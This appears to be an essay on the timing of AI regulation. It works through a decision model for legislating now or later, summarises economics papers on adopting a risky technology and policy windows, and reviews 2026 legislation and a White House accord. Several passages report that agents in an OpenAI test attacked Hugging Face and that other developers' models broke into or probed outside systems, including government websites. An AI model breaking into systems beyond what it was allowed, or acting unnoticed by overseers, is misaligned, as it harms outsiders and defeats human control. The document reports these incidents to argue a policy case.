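If legislators could always act later, q would be zero. Waiting would then cost 2 and acting now at least 10, so the option to decide later would be worth at least 8. Acting now is better only when

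q > (8 + 20m) ÷ 18

| Chance that a rule made now fails (m) | Loss from acting now | Act now if q is above | Act now if q is above, when repeal is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 20 | Never | 0.78 |

If a rule has only a 50% chance of working, waiting is at least as good as acting now, however likely legislators are to lose the opportunity to act later. The last column differs only in assuming that legislators can repeal a needless rule after it has imposed half its cost, which reduces the loss from acting now to 6 + 20m. Colorado and the EU both changed AI rules before companies had to comply with them, so repealing a rule before it imposes its full cost is realistic for a while, but probably less so after that.

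The size of the harm matters too. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, and repeal were not easy, the figures in the third column would fall to 0.04, 0.24 and 0.55. As the harm grows further, each figure approaches m, so the choice comes down to whether legislators are more likely to act too late or to write a rule that doesn't work.

Building government capacity lowers q. Suppose q is 0.5, and spending 1 on expert staff and monitoring cuts it to 0.25. The loss from waiting then falls from 11 to 7.5, including the money spent. That is less than the loss of 10 from passing a permanent rule now, even one that is certain to work. A rule that is certain to work and easy to repeal would reduce the loss further, to 6.

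The example assumes that legislators eventually learn the truth and then write a rule that fits, which favours waiting. But it also favours acting now, by assuming that a rule passed today takes effect in time.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly a society should adopt a technology whose dangers it doesn't yet know. Every industry in their model can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back, and they suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become.

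They start with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is a little evidence that none is coming. After t years, the chance has fallen to

0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ [0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8]

which is about 8% after 20 years. They also assume that half the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces.

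On these numbers, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last industries should switch after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, they should wait almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula also implies that the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Rapid progress therefore brings the first uses forward but delays the riskiest ones. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its future benefits are very large, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

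This result holds only when the damage would be greater than the technology's benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt faster. Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

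They also assume that society learns about the danger just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which regulators can discover a harm only after people start using the technology.

Whether society can stop using AI later can determine whether it is worth starting. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 a year. The first year of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2, so it isn't worthwhile on its own. But if that year reveals whether AI is harmful, society can stop if it is and continue if it isn't. The second year is then worth 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, and the two years together are worth 0.4. If society couldn't stop, two years of full use would be worth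 −0.4.

Gans works out how the prospect of learning more changes the best initial rate of AI adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; some pessimists adopt faster |
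| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Both kinds of learning apply to AI, depending on the harm. Developers can learn from tests that an agent can break into other computers, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, although that test harmed an outsider. Laboratory tests reveal much less about how people will adapt. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI makes it harder to assess students and might discourage them from studying, but could also give them personal teaching. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools to make the opposite point, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from classrooms after discovering that they harm learning.

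Caution about adoption therefore makes most sense when testers can find a danger in advance and the harm would be irreversible. Both papers assume that a government can restrict new uses as soon as it wants to, so they cover only part of the timing problem. A later paper by Gans found that holding companies liable for harm after it occurs worked better than advance restrictions in many of the situations he modelled. That result is hard to apply to a disaster whose damages no company could pay.

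### How the chance to act can disappear or return

A measure can become less effective even as the evidence for it improves. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this problem to pandemics. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know enough to be sure that a closure is justified, it may achieve very little.

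Kolt and colleagues think AI could develop in a similar way because its abilities sometimes appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 model, when announced, solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test on which earlier models had managed 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. A regulator who waited for steady progress towards a dangerous ability might not see any before the ability appeared.

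Early action can also be a mistake. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.

In politics, a lost chance to act can return. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists. He thought that public recognition of a problem, specialists' proposals, and political circumstances such as elections and the national mood usually develop separately. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and an advocate with a proposal ready can get it passed. The window may close soon afterwards because attention moves elsewhere, an attempt to legislate fails, or people feel they have dealt with the problem.

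President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. But a crisis and a ready proposal aren't always enough to pass a law. After a gunman killed 26 people at an American primary school in December 2012, senators prepared a bipartisan bill to extend background checks on gun buyers. It had strong public support, but in April 2013 it got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

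If serious but survivable accidents come first, the policy windows that follow may give legislators another chance to act and so lower q. These windows won't help if the first accident is a catastrophe.

### The response to the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are the best test so far of whether alarm leads to legislation. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems in OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

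Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, within two weeks of the attack. WLRN reports that in September two House members announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Three senators were also revising a 2023 safety bill. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

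By 4 December Congress had not passed any of the new frontier-safety bills. Ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports, but Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. At the time, the House had only one more working week before it broke for the midterm elections. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

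California passed AI laws while Congress was deadlocked. In early September Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Lau and colleagues also list 13 bills on child safety, seven on data centres and 13 more on AI, the last group signed on 30 September. One of the AI bills stops employers from leaving discipline and dismissal decisions to AI alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that Newsom also signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

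The incidents can't explain all of these laws, because states were already passing AI laws in large numbers before the alarm. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto in May, according to Broadband Breakfast. SB 813 dates from 2025, when it failed to pass. The summer's events may have helped it pass later, which would fit Kingdon's view that advocates with finished proposals benefit most from a policy window.

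### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. It had already issued an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the order in June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy.

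On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Each company promised to set up internal controls, create an oversight team, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee review the findings. In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim to" have a committee of each board meet by then.

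The accord is faster than legislation. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, about a year and a half after its law passed. But hiring an auditor is only the first step in an audit, and no law forces a signatory to act on what the auditor finds. A company could also leave the accord if a rival ignored it.

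The accord might also close the policy window, but it hasn't so far. Members of Congress have proposed stronger bills since it was signed, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

Voluntary restraint can create legal trouble for the companies too. In September, after several of the companies' leaders called for slower AI development, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A statute requiring the same restraint would largely remove that risk, so the companies have a reason to want one.

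Federal agencies could investigate without waiting for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the security incidents. The White House also created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose head promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February. These inquiries could give legislators better evidence, but they don't place new safety duties on developers.

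### Better rules or only more proposals

The proposals have become more ambitious since the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing AI research. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act, none of the three would displace stronger state laws.

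Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, and it also comes closest to fitting the July attack. Under it, evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen what the agents were doing, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Approval before release would have come too late. An off-switch helps only if someone notices the problem, and the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act warned that agents could launch such an attack without anyone noticing.

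It is hard to tell how much the alarm improved these texts, because much of the FRONTIER Act predates it. The sections on self-improving AI are a clearer change. Trahan added hers in the autumn, and Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE draft as the first bill to address the subject directly. But AI companies had begun to warn about self-improving AI by then, so the hacking incidents may not have been the main cause.

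Much of the public concern is also about other subjects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. In November a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a company accused of helping China get restricted chips drew attention to exports. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip limits to the defence bill. Because sponsors had already written several chip bills and Congress passes a defence bill every year, the limits may become law sooner than any of the safety proposals, but they would do little to stop an American company's agents from escaping a test.

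The alarm has therefore led to more ambitious federal proposals and probably helped some state laws pass, but it has not yet led to a binding federal rule on frontier safety.

### How long a federal rule would take

The new Congress will be more favourable to regulation but may still be unable to pass much. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, so they need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, where an override takes 290 votes if everyone is present. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

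There are reasons to expect faster progress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to work on AI safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that public interest and pressure from state laws had made her more optimistic than she had been a year earlier. Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, although the companies can refuse.

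Even if the SAFE draft passed quickly, most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, they would apply from January 2029, almost two and a half years after the attack on Hugging Face.

A rough calculation shows what that delay could mean for q. Suppose that a catastrophe follows a warning like the July attack by three years on average, and that it is equally likely to strike in any month until it does. The chance that it comes before a law that takes two and a half years is

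1 − e^(−2.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.57

If the law took effect within one year of the warning, q would be 0.28. In the worked example, where the damage was 100 and repeal was not easy, a q of 0.57 justifies passing a rule now if the rule is certain to work, but not if it has a 20% chance of not fitting. A q of 0.28 justifies waiting in both cases. The three-year average is a guess, and q would be higher if the catastrophe might come without warning.

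Legislators can shorten the delay without having every detailed rule ready. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill passed, long before the testing rules took effect. That power would lower q only if officials recognised the danger in time and the secretary was willing to order a halt.
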